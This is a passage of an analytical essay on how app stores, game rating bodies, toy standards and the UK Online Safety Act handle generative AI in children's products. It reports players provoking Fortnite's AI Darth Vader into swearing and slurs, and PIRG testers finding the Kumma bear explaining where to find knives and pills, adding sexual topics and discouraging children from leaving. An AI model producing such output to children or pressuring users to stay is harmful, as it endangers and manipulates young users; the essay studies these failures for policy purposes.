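Both sides had a point. A 4+ rating based on an ordinary email program did not reflect what a language model might write. But 17+ was normally for apps with things like sexual content or gambling, and it seems excessive for a tool that helps people answer meeting requests. Apple's two options also implied different purposes for a rating. A 17+ rating would have warned parents that the app could generate almost anything, while filtering would have let the app keep its 4+ rating because the developer had reduced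 the risk. The current questionnaire still does not make clear whether a generative app should be rated by what it could generate or by the risk that remains after filtering.

In 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ age ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, re-rated existing apps using developers' earlier answers, and added questions about controls, capabilities, medical topics and violence. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer the new questions, after which Apple would block their updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. In an email reported by 9to5Mac, Apple also told developers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when judging how often sensitive content appears. Developers could therefore no longer answer only for the parts of an app that people had written. They also had to estimate how often the app would generate sensitive content,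 without a method for doing so.

Since 16 November 2026, Apple's questionnaire has also included the descriptor "Dating and Relationships", which covers both virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content and dating between real people. Apple defines such a companion as a persistent character, avatar or conversational partner whose sexual or romantic exchanges may be "scripted or generated". An app that includes either is rated at least 18+, however often the content appears. Developers have until 12 January 2027 to answer for all apps, according to the notice that appears with Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

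Because of those three words, it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the flirting in advance. Apple rates the kind of relationship the app offers, which the developer knows before anyone uses it. *AI Girlfriend* is an easy case because its App Store listing offers "romantic moments, flirty conversations". The rule also makes sense for companions that go further than their users wanted. Hwb, a Welsh Government website for schools, describes the companion app Replika as unsuitable for under-18s and notes that users have reported it starting sexual conversations unprompted.

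General assistants are harder to classify. If a homework chatbot plays a fourteen-year-old's girlfriend for an evening because he asked it to, it is unclear whether it counts as a romantic companion. The words "features" and "persistent character" suggest that Apple means products designed for romance, but a general chatbot that remembers him and resumes the role the next day is also fairly persistent. Counting every model that can be talked into romance would make most capable chatbots 18+, while counting only products sold as companions would let developers avoid the rating by marketing the same behaviour as creative writing. Many apps have yet to make the declaration, so it is too early to know which chatbots Apple will count.

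### What Apple's reviewers can check

Unlike IARC, Apple has staff look at every app before publishing it. Under its guidelines, developers must supply a working login and keep their servers running during the review, so a reviewer can ask the homework chatbot about the trenches and read that day's answers.

Several of Apple's rules are meant to keep an app close to what the reviewer saw. Rule 2.5.2 of the *App Review Guidelines* (2025) forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features. This works for an ordinary game, but it does not cover the homework chatbot's model, which the developer can replace on its own servers without sending new code to the phone.

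Apple's Rule 2.3.1 banned hidden, dormant or undocumented features and required developers to describe new features and product changes to reviewers in specific terms. In October 2026, Apple moved the ban on hidden features to a new rule, 2.5.19, which stresses that an app must not misrepresent itself during review and change after approval. The ban targets features that a developer has concealed. A gruesome answer to a child that the developer did not expect is not a concealed feature, and nobody could have documented it. A new model might count as a product change, but reviewers would depend on the developer to report it.

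Under Guideline 4.7, Apple allows apps to offer certain software that is not in the app file its reviewers receive, explicitly including chatbots, mini games and streamed games. The developer is responsible for all of this software and must filter objectionable material, give users a way to report content, respond promptly, and provide an index of the software. Rule 4.7.5 requires the app to let users identify any software that exceeds the app's age rating, and to restrict access to it based on the user's verified or declared age.

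These requirements suit an app with hundreds of chatbot characters, because its developer can list them all, mark the vampire boyfriend as adult and block thirteen-year-olds from that character. They help much less with the homework chatbot, where the same software produces both the answer about letters home and the one about shrapnel. The index would have a single entry, so the developer could not mark the shrapnel answer separately.

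Apple has also put generative apps under its rule on user-generated content. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that the October 2026 version of guideline 1.2 applies to apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share" content, and that it lists "AI content creation apps" alongside social media. Such apps need a filter, a way to report offensive content, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. The filter and the reporting tool are useful in a chatbot, but the blocking requirement makes little sense in an app where a child talks only to software, because there is no other user to block.

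A rule Apple added to its guidelines in June 2026 suits generative apps better than it first appears to. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that developers are responsible for removing content that breaks the rules, and that if Apple finds any, it will ask them to remove it and submit a plan to improve compliance. Removing one chatbot answer achieves almost nothing, but the plan could include better instructions, a stronger filter or a different model, all of which affect future answers.

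Rijo notes that Apple's announcement of the October changes is stronger than the rule itself. The announcement requires apps to "proactively prevent and remove" intimate images of people who did not consent, including AI-generated ones. The guideline lists such images among the "challenges" these apps present, then requires the general safeguards. This difference matters for image generators because prevention applies before the image exists, while removal only helps once someone has seen it.

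### Google Play's separate policy

Google Play uses IARC's self-declared ratings, described earlier, and then adds a separate policy for generative apps.

Under Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both*, Google Play blocks users it has determined to be minors from acquiring 18+ apps in the European Economic Area, the UK, Australia, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland, and hides mature apps from their searches there. Developers must repeat the rating questionnaire when an app update changes the content or features enough to affect their answers. A new model on a server may well change the content, but it does not require an app update, so developers don't get the usual prompt to reconsider their answers.

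The rating authorities have not given developers much specific guidance either. ESRB's criteria for non-game apps include entries for social media, streaming, promotional, and educational or news apps, but none for chatbots. The homework chatbot would probably count as educational, and ESRB generally rates such apps lower than others with similar content. A lower rating is reasonable when the chatbot answers a question about the Battle of the Somme, but less so when a teenager asks it about something other than homework.

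The separate policy is better suited to how these systems work. Google requires developers of generative apps to prohibit and prevent output that its store bans, such as content that facilitates child abuse or deception. Developers must let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and Google says they should use those reports to improve their filtering and moderation. So if the girl's father reports the shrapnel answer, the developer is supposed to use his report to improve how the app handles later answers, which matters more than deleting that one.

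Google also separates generated content from user-generated content. *User Generated Content* defines the latter as content that users contribute and that at least some other users can see. This covers a generated picture that a user posts to a feed inside the app, whose developer would then have to follow both policies, but not a chatbot's private answer. Google's division is clearer than Apple's, and it means the developer of the homework chatbot doesn't have to provide a blocking tool when users have no contact with one another.

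Google's policy is mainly about content that the store bans for everyone, which leaves a gap where age ratings are supposed to help. An accurate, unpleasant description of a wound may be suitable for a sixteen-year-old studying history but not for a seven-year-old, and the policy has no separate standard for the two. Google also does not specify how well prevention has to work. A developer whose filter misses 1 in 100 prohibited outputs and one whose filter misses 1 in 100,000 could both say they have taken steps to prevent such content.

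### How accurate the ratings are

The public evidence consists mostly of examples of serious mistakes, which can't show what share of generative apps have the wrong rating. Measuring that share would require testing a random sample of apps, using each as a child might, and comparing the results with the stores' criteria.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a 12+ rating in the App Store in 2025 while offering an animated companion called Ani. The journalist Casey Newton found that Ani would readily describe virtual sex, including bondage, according to 9to5Mac, which called this inconsistent with the rating.

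By Apple's own standards at the time, 9to5Mac was right. Apple's older scale, which it still uses for devices running earlier operating systems, allows "infrequent or mild" sexual content at 12+ and requires 17+ for "frequent or intense". Bondage scenes on request are not mild, so the only real defence would have been that they were infrequent, because most people used Grok for other things and never met Ani. That argument measures frequency across all of Grok's conversations, and it would let any large chatbot offset an adult feature with ordinary questions. Under the new companion descriptor, an app with a romantic or sexual companion is rated 18+ however few people use the companion, so this defence no longer works. If Apple regarded Ani's descriptions as graphic sexual content, the app could not be in the store at any age rating.

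MacRumors reports that Apple has also threatened to remove Grok from the store under guideline 1.2. That rule concerns moderation, so the threat does not show what the age rating should have been. It suggests that Apple's strongest means of enforcement is its power to remove an app, and that the age label plays a smaller part.

*Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, by the US campaign group the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), makes broader accusations. It objects to the 13+ ratings of Instagram, Snapchat and Roblox, and cites 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) a month on Snapchat. These are mostly complaints about Apple's criteria. Apple rates social media apps 13+ unless something else in them raises the rating, so an app can have the correct rating under Apple's rules and still expose teenagers to blackmail. NCOSE's examples therefore shouldn't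 be counted as the same kind of error as Grok's.

The largest known case involves apps that remove clothes from photographs of real people, often called "nudify" apps. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation that traced more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many were presented as everyday services such as language tuition or AI workout coaching. Once installed, an app contacted a server, which selected either the harmless version or a tool for making explicit images and videos. Installing the app through an ad on one of Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week, and users could pay through Apple and Google.

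The figure of 400 includes websites, so it is not a count of apps in the stores. The case is still a serious failure of review, but it is weak evidence that generative systems are unpredictable, because these developers knew exactly what their apps would do and hid it. A dishonest developer could hide a casino or a library of pornographic films the same way. The case does show that a questionnaire is of little use when the developer lies, since answers describing a workout coach would produce a label for a workout coach.

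Apple, Google and Meta all say they enforce policies against such content. Apple points out that it already forbade nudify apps and hidden features. It also says that in the previous year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Without an estimate of how many bad apps Apple missed, these figures don't show whether its reviewers catch most of them or a small fraction.

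Tsai, a Mac developer who blogs about Apple, argues that App Review cannot defend against apps that change after approval and can only act against them later. If so, strengthening the wording of a rule that the apps had already broken will not help much. Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, on the developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed for manipulative or misleading behaviour. According to Shoemaker, Apple's letter cited no specific app, version, date or screenshot, and the developer had done none of the things it listed as examples. Shoemaker is hardly neutral about his successors, but the problem is plausible, because an honest developer may not know what a reviewer saw when rules are vague and a product's output varies.

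### Rating what an app can do

Apple could avoid most of these difficulties by rating what an app can do instead of trying to predict its content. It already rates browsers this way. Any app with unrestricted web access is rated at least 16+, whichever sites the user visits. Nobody has to estimate how often a browser displays violence, and the rating stays accurate when the web changes.

Apple extended this approach in September 2026, according to PPC Land, by requiring developers who submit apps to declare whether users can spread or interact with one another's content through a feed or similar feature. Apps that allow this are rated at least 13+. Apple could add "generated content" as a capability in the same way. Developers would always know whether their app generates content, and changing the model would not make the label wrong.

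It is hard to choose an age rating for content that can't be predicted. Apple rates unrestricted web access 16+, but it allows user-generated content alone at 4+, and messaging between users too. A 4+ app may therefore contain drawings, messages or videos that its developer had never seen when Apple rated it, although Apple's page for parents describes 4+ apps as containing no objectionable content. Apple therefore doesn't always require a high rating for unpredictable content. It accepts a low one for user-generated content and expects the developer to moderate what users post.

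App stores could rate generated content by either precedent. A parent could compare a chatbot to a browser because a child can ask it about anything, while its developer could compare it to a moderated drawing app because the company filters what appears. The developer's comparison is better in one respect, because the developer controls the model's instructions and filters, while a browser company controls very little of the web. But developers may use that control well or badly, and a single age rating for every generative app would again treat a carefully built homework chatbot the same as a careless one.

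A high age would also affect many apps. BlueMail, an email program, would go from 4+ to 16+ because of its drafting tool. PPC Land describes a similar problem with the social media question, which could in principle apply to a recipe app with public comments. If half the apps on a child's phone were 16+ because each had a button for rewriting text, parents would probably start ignoring the rating. But with a low age, the new label would add almost nothing to the present system.

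Some existing criteria take account of how well a company controls unpredictable content. ESRB generally rates a social media app "Teen" if its rules forbid nudity and graphic violence outside the news, and "Mature" if they allow either. Such rules are easy to check, but a company can get the lower rating even if users break them. The German rating body USK also considers enforcement. Google lists social networks that thoroughly review, filter or moderate all user-generated content among the apps that can receive USK's lowest rating. To rate a chatbot this way, USK would have to judge whether its filters work, whereas ESRB would read the developer's policy.

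Apple also lets developers declare that an app's social media features are disabled for users under 13, provided that the app at least checks the age range supplied by Apple's system before turning those features on. The app's overall rating can then be lower than 13+. Apple does not offer its own assistant, Siri AI, to anyone under 13.

The homework chatbot could have a similar option, such as "detailed violence disabled for users under 13". That would be more useful to the girl's parents than a guess about how often war comes up across all users, but harder to verify than the social media option. A reviewer can check that a developer has switched off a feed. An instruction to leave out detailed violence only makes such answers less likely, so the developer would still have to test how often the model follows it in conversations with children.

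## Games and toys whose characters improvise

Unlike the homework chatbot, video games and teddy bears mostly have fixed content that can be rated, and rating bodies and test laboratories have long-established ways of checking them. In 2025, two such products got into trouble after their makers added a language model.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Fortnite, made by Epic Games, is a shooting game in which players fight until one person or team is left. ESRB rates it Teen, meaning generally suitable from age 13. ESRB's entry, *Fortnite Battle Royale*, lists the types of gun, the burst of coloured light when an enemy is defeated, and the swear words in the song lyrics. Another version of the entry adds "Crude Humor" for a water ride with yellow-tinted water and a painted character shaped like faeces.

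On 16 May 2025, Epic added a conversational Darth Vader to Fortnite, using technology from Google and the voice company ElevenLabs. According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*, he responded to nearby players' spoken and typed messages in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. In a statement published by Disney, Jones's family said he had wanted "fans of all ages" to keep experiencing the character.

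Players immediately tried to make Vader misbehave. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes one clip in which he swore back at a player who had sworn at him and another in which he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people and talked about pornography. Dark Horizons repeats a less certain list from another website, which includes threats, insults to languages other than English, and Vader killing players on his own side for calling him "daddy".

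Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. The same day, Epic announced a fix for a different reply, explaining that Vader had been responding to a player's prompt about "carcinogens". The player was probably trying to get Vader to say a British word for cigarettes that is also a slur. Epic made both fixes after players had found the replies.

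Epic had taken some precautions. Parents could switch off communication with AI features. Players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader, and anyone could report his replies, according to EpicFlix's *AI-Powered Darth Vader in Fortnite Sparks Controversy with Inappropriate Responses*.

The Teen rating was not obviously wrong. ESRB allows "infrequent use of strong language" at that level, so a few swear words from Vader might have fitted it. But the entry's only language descriptor was for song lyrics. The mismatch was larger in Europe, where Fortnite has a PEGI 12 rating for frequent mild violence, according to Family Gaming Database. Under IARC's published definitions, PEGI 12 permits only mild bad language and no sexual expletives, and discrimination can make a game PEGI 18. If a scriptwriter had given Vader the same slur,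 PEGI would at least have had to consider a much higher rating.

The Teen rating also came with the notice "Users Interact", which ESRB's *Ratings Guide* defines as possible exposure to unfiltered user-generated content, including communication between users. Vader is not a user, so the notice did not cover him. A thirteen-year-old who plays with strangers will often hear worse from them, but a parent who had turned off chat with strangers for that reason would hardly have expected the same language from a character supplied by the game's own publisher.

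ESRB's notice "Online Music Not Rated by the ESRB" would be easier to adapt. It warns that the rating does not cover songs streamed or downloaded as add-ons for music games. A notice that ESRB had not rated a game's generated speech would be just as accurate, but the guide has no such notice.

### Ratings for player-made games

Fortnite is also a platform on which outside developers and players publish their own games, known as islands. Since 14 November 2023, Epic has required an IARC rating for everything playable in Fortnite, including its own games (Epic Games, *IARC Ratings in Fortnite are Coming Soon*, 2023). Developers could fill in the IARC questionnaire from 16 October, and Epic said it would delist any island still unrated on 14 November.

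Fortnite Creative's rating process resembles Google Play's, including the rule on when developers must retake the questionnaire. But Epic also reviews every submission and rejects islands whose developers answered incorrectly, according to Epic Games' *IARC Overview and FAQs in Fortnite Creative*. An island rated above Teen in North America or PEGI 12 in Europe can't appear in that region.

Epic tells developers not to treat their islands as user-generated content when they answer the rating questions. This is sensible because developers know whether their islands contain blood. But the answers must also cover all dialogue, and a developer who connects a talking wizard to a language model has no script to read. The questions about interaction don't help, because they are about whether users can communicate with each other. Epic says the developer of a single-player island can answer no, so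 an island built around a wizard who will discuss anything could be published without the "Users Interact" notice.

Epic itself treats generated characters differently. In April 2026, it released tools for building them, but only for testing, and developers would have to wait for a later beta version to publish islands that used them (Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations*, 2026). Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) now forbid characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance or to play a romantic partner, and attempts to get round Epic's safety systems. A developer who breaks these rules can lose their account, according to Wccftech's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations*. Epic also adds its own filters and a parental control. If a player mentions self-harm, for example, the character is meant to direct them to professional help (Epic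 Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*).

The ban on romantic partners is easy to check because it concerns the character's description, a short, fixed text that the developer writes. A reviewer can read it in a minute and see whether it describes a girlfriend. But this check would probably not have stopped Vader, because Epic presumably never asked for a Vader who used slurs.

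### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Moneywise. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma, a stuffed rocket and two robots for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. Companies marketed the four toys for children between 3 and 12, as Data Privacy + Security Insider reports. The testers talked to the toys, raised subjects unsuitable for children, and said they had to leave.

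Kumma explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. PIRG wrote that one toy (Kumma) discussed "very adult sexual topics" at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not brought up (reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). A photo caption in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025) calls its talk about sex "unprompted", which seems too strong, because PIRG's wording suggests that the testers had raised some sexual topics and the bear went further. A five-year-old is less likely than a tester to start such a conversation, but a bear that adds its own ideas is more worrying than one that only answers.

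PIRG found that the toys' safeguards varied and sometimes broke down entirely. Two toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving. PIRG also objected to the collection of children's voices, which is a matter for privacy law. Like the tests by researchers posing as teenagers, these tests don't show how often an ordinary child would encounter a failure.

A day after PIRG published the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. Kumma was back on sale by 27 November. In December, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks, but that safeguards in AI toys still varied in effectiveness.

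### Why toy safety tests missed the conversation

Toy safety standards mostly concern the physical object. Laboratories testing to ASTM F963, the main American standard, look for small parts a child could choke on, sharp edges, fabric that burns too easily, and toxic metals such as lead. PIRG's annual report has long dealt with similar hazards. According to NYPIRG (2025), the 2025 edition covers lead, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic), water beads, and counterfeit dolls that were almost certainly untested.

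Testing a few samples works for these hazards because toys from the same production line are nearly identical and change little after sale. If a teddy bear's eyes stay on in laboratory tests, they should stay on in other bears from that line. Older talking toys were not much harder to check, because a doll with twelve recorded phrases has a fixed script that a parent can listen to in full in the shop.

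The American standard also limits how loud a toy can be, but it has no test for what the toy says. Kumma's words came from a language model over the internet, so they could change without any physical change to the bear. Two bears that passed the same tests could hold completely different conversations, as could the same bear in October and in December.

PIRG's finding that some toys discourage children from leaving shows another gap in age ratings. A stuffed toy that acts dismayed when a four-year-old says goodbye doesn't need a PEGI rating, although PEGI now rates a video game 12 if it takes away something players have already earned because they did not come back. PEGI chose that rating partly because younger children don't understand the penalty.

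### How game rating bodies treat interaction and generated speech

Under the wider criteria that PEGI introduced in June 2026, a game gets an 18 if it lets players communicate with no muting, blocking, moderation or reporting, although PEGI expects few such games (Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026*, 2026). Neither those minutes nor the slides in which PEGI presented the criteria mention generated dialogue. Even if PEGI had applied the rule to Vader, Fortnite would probably have avoided the 18, because parents could switch him off and players could report him. The rule doesn't obviously apply to a single-player game with an improvising character. PEGI's "parental guidance" label wouldn't cover such a game either, because it is meant for some non-game apps (PEGI's *What do the labels mean?*).

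Examiners in the Netherlands and the UK play the games that go through PEGI's traditional process, so they could talk to a generated character, but they would hear only a small sample of what it can say. They also can't do this for most products, because PEGI now issues about 1,500 ratings a day, roughly as many as it used to issue in a year.

PEGI has started to deal with games that change after release. It planned to reclassify some existing games, especially online ones, from 1 October 2026. Games with loot boxes are fairly easy to find, but PEGI has no database showing which games pressure players to return. It would presumably have the same difficulty finding games that added a generated character after release, unless it asked publishers.

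ESRB has declined to follow PEGI. A representative quoted by Kotaku said there were no plans to let anything outside a game's "content and context" affect its age rating. This position favours rating generated speech, because Vader's swearing is content that the game presents to the player. But Epic could not have shown ESRB the worst of the swearing in advance.

In Germany, the rating body USK shows the reasons for an age rating separately from notices about functions such as chat. Under its guiding criteria (USK, 2022), examiners should also consider risks to a child's "personal integrity" when playing. The law firm HÄRTING warns in *AI bots in online games* that AI behaviour unsuitable for minors can lead to a higher USK rating than the developer intended. That would mean judging what a character says as well as whether it can talk, but this is a law firm's warning to developers, not a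 USK rule.

In a May 2026 submission to a government review, Australia's Classification Board (2026) said its guidelines do not adequately consider online interactions, and proposed considering minimum ratings for games with online chat or unmoderated user-generated content. The submission does not mention generated dialogue. It reports that the IARC tool made 394,619 of the 405,659 classification decisions in 2024–25, or 97%, while the Board itself made 829. A new Australian rule on generated characters would therefore have little effect unless IARC added a question about them.

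Indonesia's criteria may already cover generated characters, perhaps by accident. According to the definitions on IARC's website, games rated 3+ or 7+ there can't include "online interaction features such as conversations", while 13+ games may include filtered ones. The wording doesn't require the other speaker to be a person. On a literal reading, a game with a character like Vader would be rated at least 13+, and higher if the character had no filter.

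Indonesia's approach rates a feature, not what a character said. Like Apple's rating for web access, a label such as "characters speak freely" would have stayed accurate for both Fortnite and Kumma through every update. But it would also have been the same before and after the repairs, when parents most needed to know the difference. A rating based on what Vader said would have reflected that difference, but it could have been out of date within half an hour.

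A rating could instead depend on the feature together with its safeguards. USK already gives a game a lower rating if purchases are off by default. It could treat generated speech the same way, so a character who stays silent until a parent turns on conversation would raise the rating less. The incentive may be weak, though, since in two years USK saw only one game that used the spending option.

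### Do the quick fixes make review unnecessary?

Epic stopped Vader swearing in about half an hour, and Kumma was back on sale within weeks. These cases give some support to the argument that companies should release such products, listen to complaints and repair them. A manufacturer that finds lead in a bear's paint has to persuade thousands of parents to send the bear back, whereas a change on a server can reach every bear connected to the internet.

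However, Epic's half hour started when players found the problem, which they did quickly because Fortnite is hugely popular and its players post clips. A teddy bear talks to one child in a bedroom, and a four-year-old is unlikely to file a report. A consumer group raised the alarm about Kumma only after the bear had gone on sale.

A few days of hostile testing before release would probably have caught Kumma's worst answers and Vader's swearing, though not every later slur. One of the first things a tester would try is swearing at Vader to see whether he swears back. PIRG found Kumma's problems while testing four toys, so they can't have been very rare in the kind of conversation its testers had.

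Both cases therefore support testing before release as well as repair afterwards. They support relying on an age label much less, since Fortnite's label would have been equally uninformative about Vader before and after the fix. PIRG's retest of Kumma is encouraging, but new questions would be a harder test, because matches and kinks were the subjects that had caused the scandal and FoloToy had good reason to fix those first.

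## Which chatbots the UK Online Safety Act covers

Apple requires an age rating, however rough, before it will list the homework chatbot, but the chatbot's developer may have no duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. The Act covers services that let users encounter one another's content, services that let people search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, a company whose product fits several of these descriptions has the duties that go with each. If the product fits none of them, the company has none of these duties, even if the product gives a child terrible advice.

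### Content that other users can encounter

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one where a user could encounter something that another user generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies even if nobody has ever used its sharing feature, or if such content is a tiny part of the service.

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applies the Act's definition of a user-to-user service to chatbots. A site or app is a user-to-user service if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, for instance in a group chat where several people talk to the chatbot together. A site or app also qualifies if it has a library where users publish chatbots they have made.

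If the homework chatbot's developer adds a group chat so that four classmates can revise the Somme together, the developer must then assess the risk of users encountering harmful content, take proportionate measures against it and give users an easy way to report it. A ten-year-old who revises alone may get the same answers as before.

The new duties cover only some of those answers. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February 2026 that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. If the girl asks in the group chat what shrapnel does to a face, the duties probably apply to the reply because her classmates see it, but they don't apply if she asks in a private chat in the same app.

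Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* can be read two ways on whether a chatbot's output is user-generated content. Content counts as a user's own if the user generated it with an automated tool that the user "applied", and a pupil who types a question is arguably applying the chatbot. But a bot counts as a user only if the provider of the service does not control it. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) concludes that the output of a bot the provider controls is not user-generated content, just as posts by the provider's staff would not be. Ofcom's letter makes clear that group chat brings the service under the Act, but it is less clear that the developer must then act on what its own bot writes there.

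### Search of more than one website or database

Under section 229, a search engine lets people search more than one website or database. A homework chatbot that looks things up in a single online encyclopaedia is therefore not a search service, but it becomes one if its developer adds a museum's website. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from health advice websites and patient forums.

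Search duties can apply to text that the chatbot writes itself. Section 57 of the Act defines search results as whatever the search engine presents to the user in response to a request. As Winston Taylor points out, this covers more than copies of other people's pages, so a chatbot's summary of five web pages about trench warfare presumably counts.

These duties under the Act do not cover an answer that a chatbot gives privately and without searching the web. If a chatbot searched for one question and relied on its model alone for the next in the same private conversation, the duties would apply to the first answer but not the second, and a child might not notice the difference.

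It is also unsettled whether the search duties apply to a chatbot developer that pays another company for search results. Under an exception in the Act, a service does not "include" a search engine that somebody else controls, so on a strict reading the developer could escape those duties. Winston Taylor regards this as one of the hardest questions about the Act's scope. However, the *Online Safety Act 2023* describes the operations of a search engine as enabling users to make search requests and generating the responses. A chatbot developer does both, even if another company supplies the links, so the strict reading seems weaker.

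### Pornography that the provider publishes

Parliament wrote one rule with generated output in mind. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornographic content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it. Section 226 treats whoever makes a standalone image generator available as controlling what it generates, so the company can't pass responsibility to the person who typed the prompt.

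The company must then use highly effective age checks, so that children cannot normally encounter the material. Asking users to state their age is not enough.

Section 79 exempts content that consists only of text, so the age-check rule does not cover a companion chatbot that writes sexually explicit messages to a fourteen-year-old. The company would need age checks if the chatbot sent pornographic pictures, and apparently also if it read its messages aloud, since they would no longer be only text.

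According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act only if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and "cannot generate pornographic content".

The word "cannot" is difficult to apply to a generative system, because no number of clean tests shows that an image generator will never produce pornography, just as none shows that the homework chatbot will never produce graphic violence. The Act itself is worded slightly differently and applies to services on which such content "is published or displayed". The difference could matter a great deal for a general image generator whose output filter misses one pornographic picture in 100,000, though it hardly matters for a site that advertises sexual images. The duty to ensure that children are not "normally" able to encounter pornography does leave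 some room for rare failures.

### One product in five versions

The table shows how Ofcom's reading of the Act applies to five versions of a chatbot for schools, assuming the product has enough UK users to count and each version has only the features listed.

| Version | Kind of service | Output to which the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot that writes text | None of the three | None |
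| The same chatbot with group chat | User-to-user service | What users share in the group, but not private answers |
| The same chatbot with live web search | Search service, unless someone else controls the search engine | Answers that result from a search |
| A library of characters that users make for each other | User-to-user service | Whatever those characters generate |
| An image generator able to make pornography | Service that publishes pornography | Pornographic images, which need effective age checks |

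In the first four versions, the girl could ask the same question about shrapnel, receive an identical reply and be affected in the same way, but the developer's legal position would differ.

The fourth row has the oddest consequence, because whether the Act covers a character's replies can depend on who wrote its description. For example, a character called Private Harris might answer a pupil's questions in private as a soldier of 1916. His replies are outside the Act if the developer's staff wrote his description. But if a history teacher wrote an identical description and published it in the library, Ofcom would class the replies as user-generated content, even though the same model produced them and one child read them.

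The same distinction applies to companion chatbots. Winston Taylor says Replika falls outside the user-to-user definition because users can't encounter what others generate with an AI girlfriend. Girlfriend GPT lets users share characters, which seems to bring it within the definition. Parents comparing the two probably wouldn't guess that this feature determines whether the company has to assess the risks to their child.

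### Why Parliament drew the lines there

The Act's scope predates the chatbots it now has to fit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) trace it to a government white paper of April 2019, which proposed a duty of care for online companies. In December 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government settled that the duty would cover search engines and companies that host user-generated content or help users interact.

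The government designed the Online Safety Act to address content that reaches one person from another through a company's service. For example, somebody posts a video that encourages self-harm, a recommendation algorithm spreads it, and a thirteen-year-old watches it. The company did not make the video, but it built the system that delivered it, so the law regulates that system. When someone uses a standalone chatbot, the company's own software produces the words and nobody posts anything. In ordinary terms, this makes the company more responsible for the words, but it also places the company outside a law about passing on other people's content.

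The first draft of the Bill, in May 2021, had a similar gap. It would have missed commercial pornography sites that publish their own films, because those sites have no user-generated content. By March 2022 ministers had added the separate rule on pornography to cover them.

The Act's definition of harm would suit chatbots quite well. Section 234 includes psychological harm, harm that builds up through repeated exposure to a kind of content, and harm people do to themselves because of content. This fairly closely matches what parents fear when a depressed teenager talks to a companion chatbot every night. The obstacle is the list of services the duties apply to.

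### The clones of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey

In autumn 2024, users of Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others, made chatbots imitating two dead British children. Molly Russell died at 14 from an act of self-harm, after seeing a large amount of online material about suicide and self-harm. Two teenagers murdered Brianna Ghey when she was 16. In a letter of November 2024, Ofcom mentioned these "virtual clones" without naming the platform. It also mentioned an American teenager who died after growing attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character.

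The clones fit the Act well because they resemble posts. A user wrote each character and published it where others could find it. Anyone could report it, and the company could take it down so that nobody else would find it there. Reporting a clone therefore achieves much more than reporting a single answer from the homework chatbot, where there is no character to remove.

Ofcom goes further and treats everything such a character generates as user-generated content. This is a broader reading, because the user wrote a description, perhaps a few lines long, and the platform's model composed the replies. But if Ofcom counted only the description, a platform could remove a clone with an offensive biography and ignore one that had an innocent biography but encouraged children to hurt themselves.

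The Act may not require removal even of a chatbot it clearly covers. Ofcom called the case distressing but did not claim in its letter that the clones were illegal, and a polite imitation of a dead girl might be neither illegal nor within the Act's categories of content harmful to children. Ofcom also could not have enforced the duties at that point, because those on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025.

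### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available on the social network X and as a separate service. In late 2025, reports emerged that people were using it to "undress" photographs of real women and children. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes photo-realistic images appearing on X in very large numbers.

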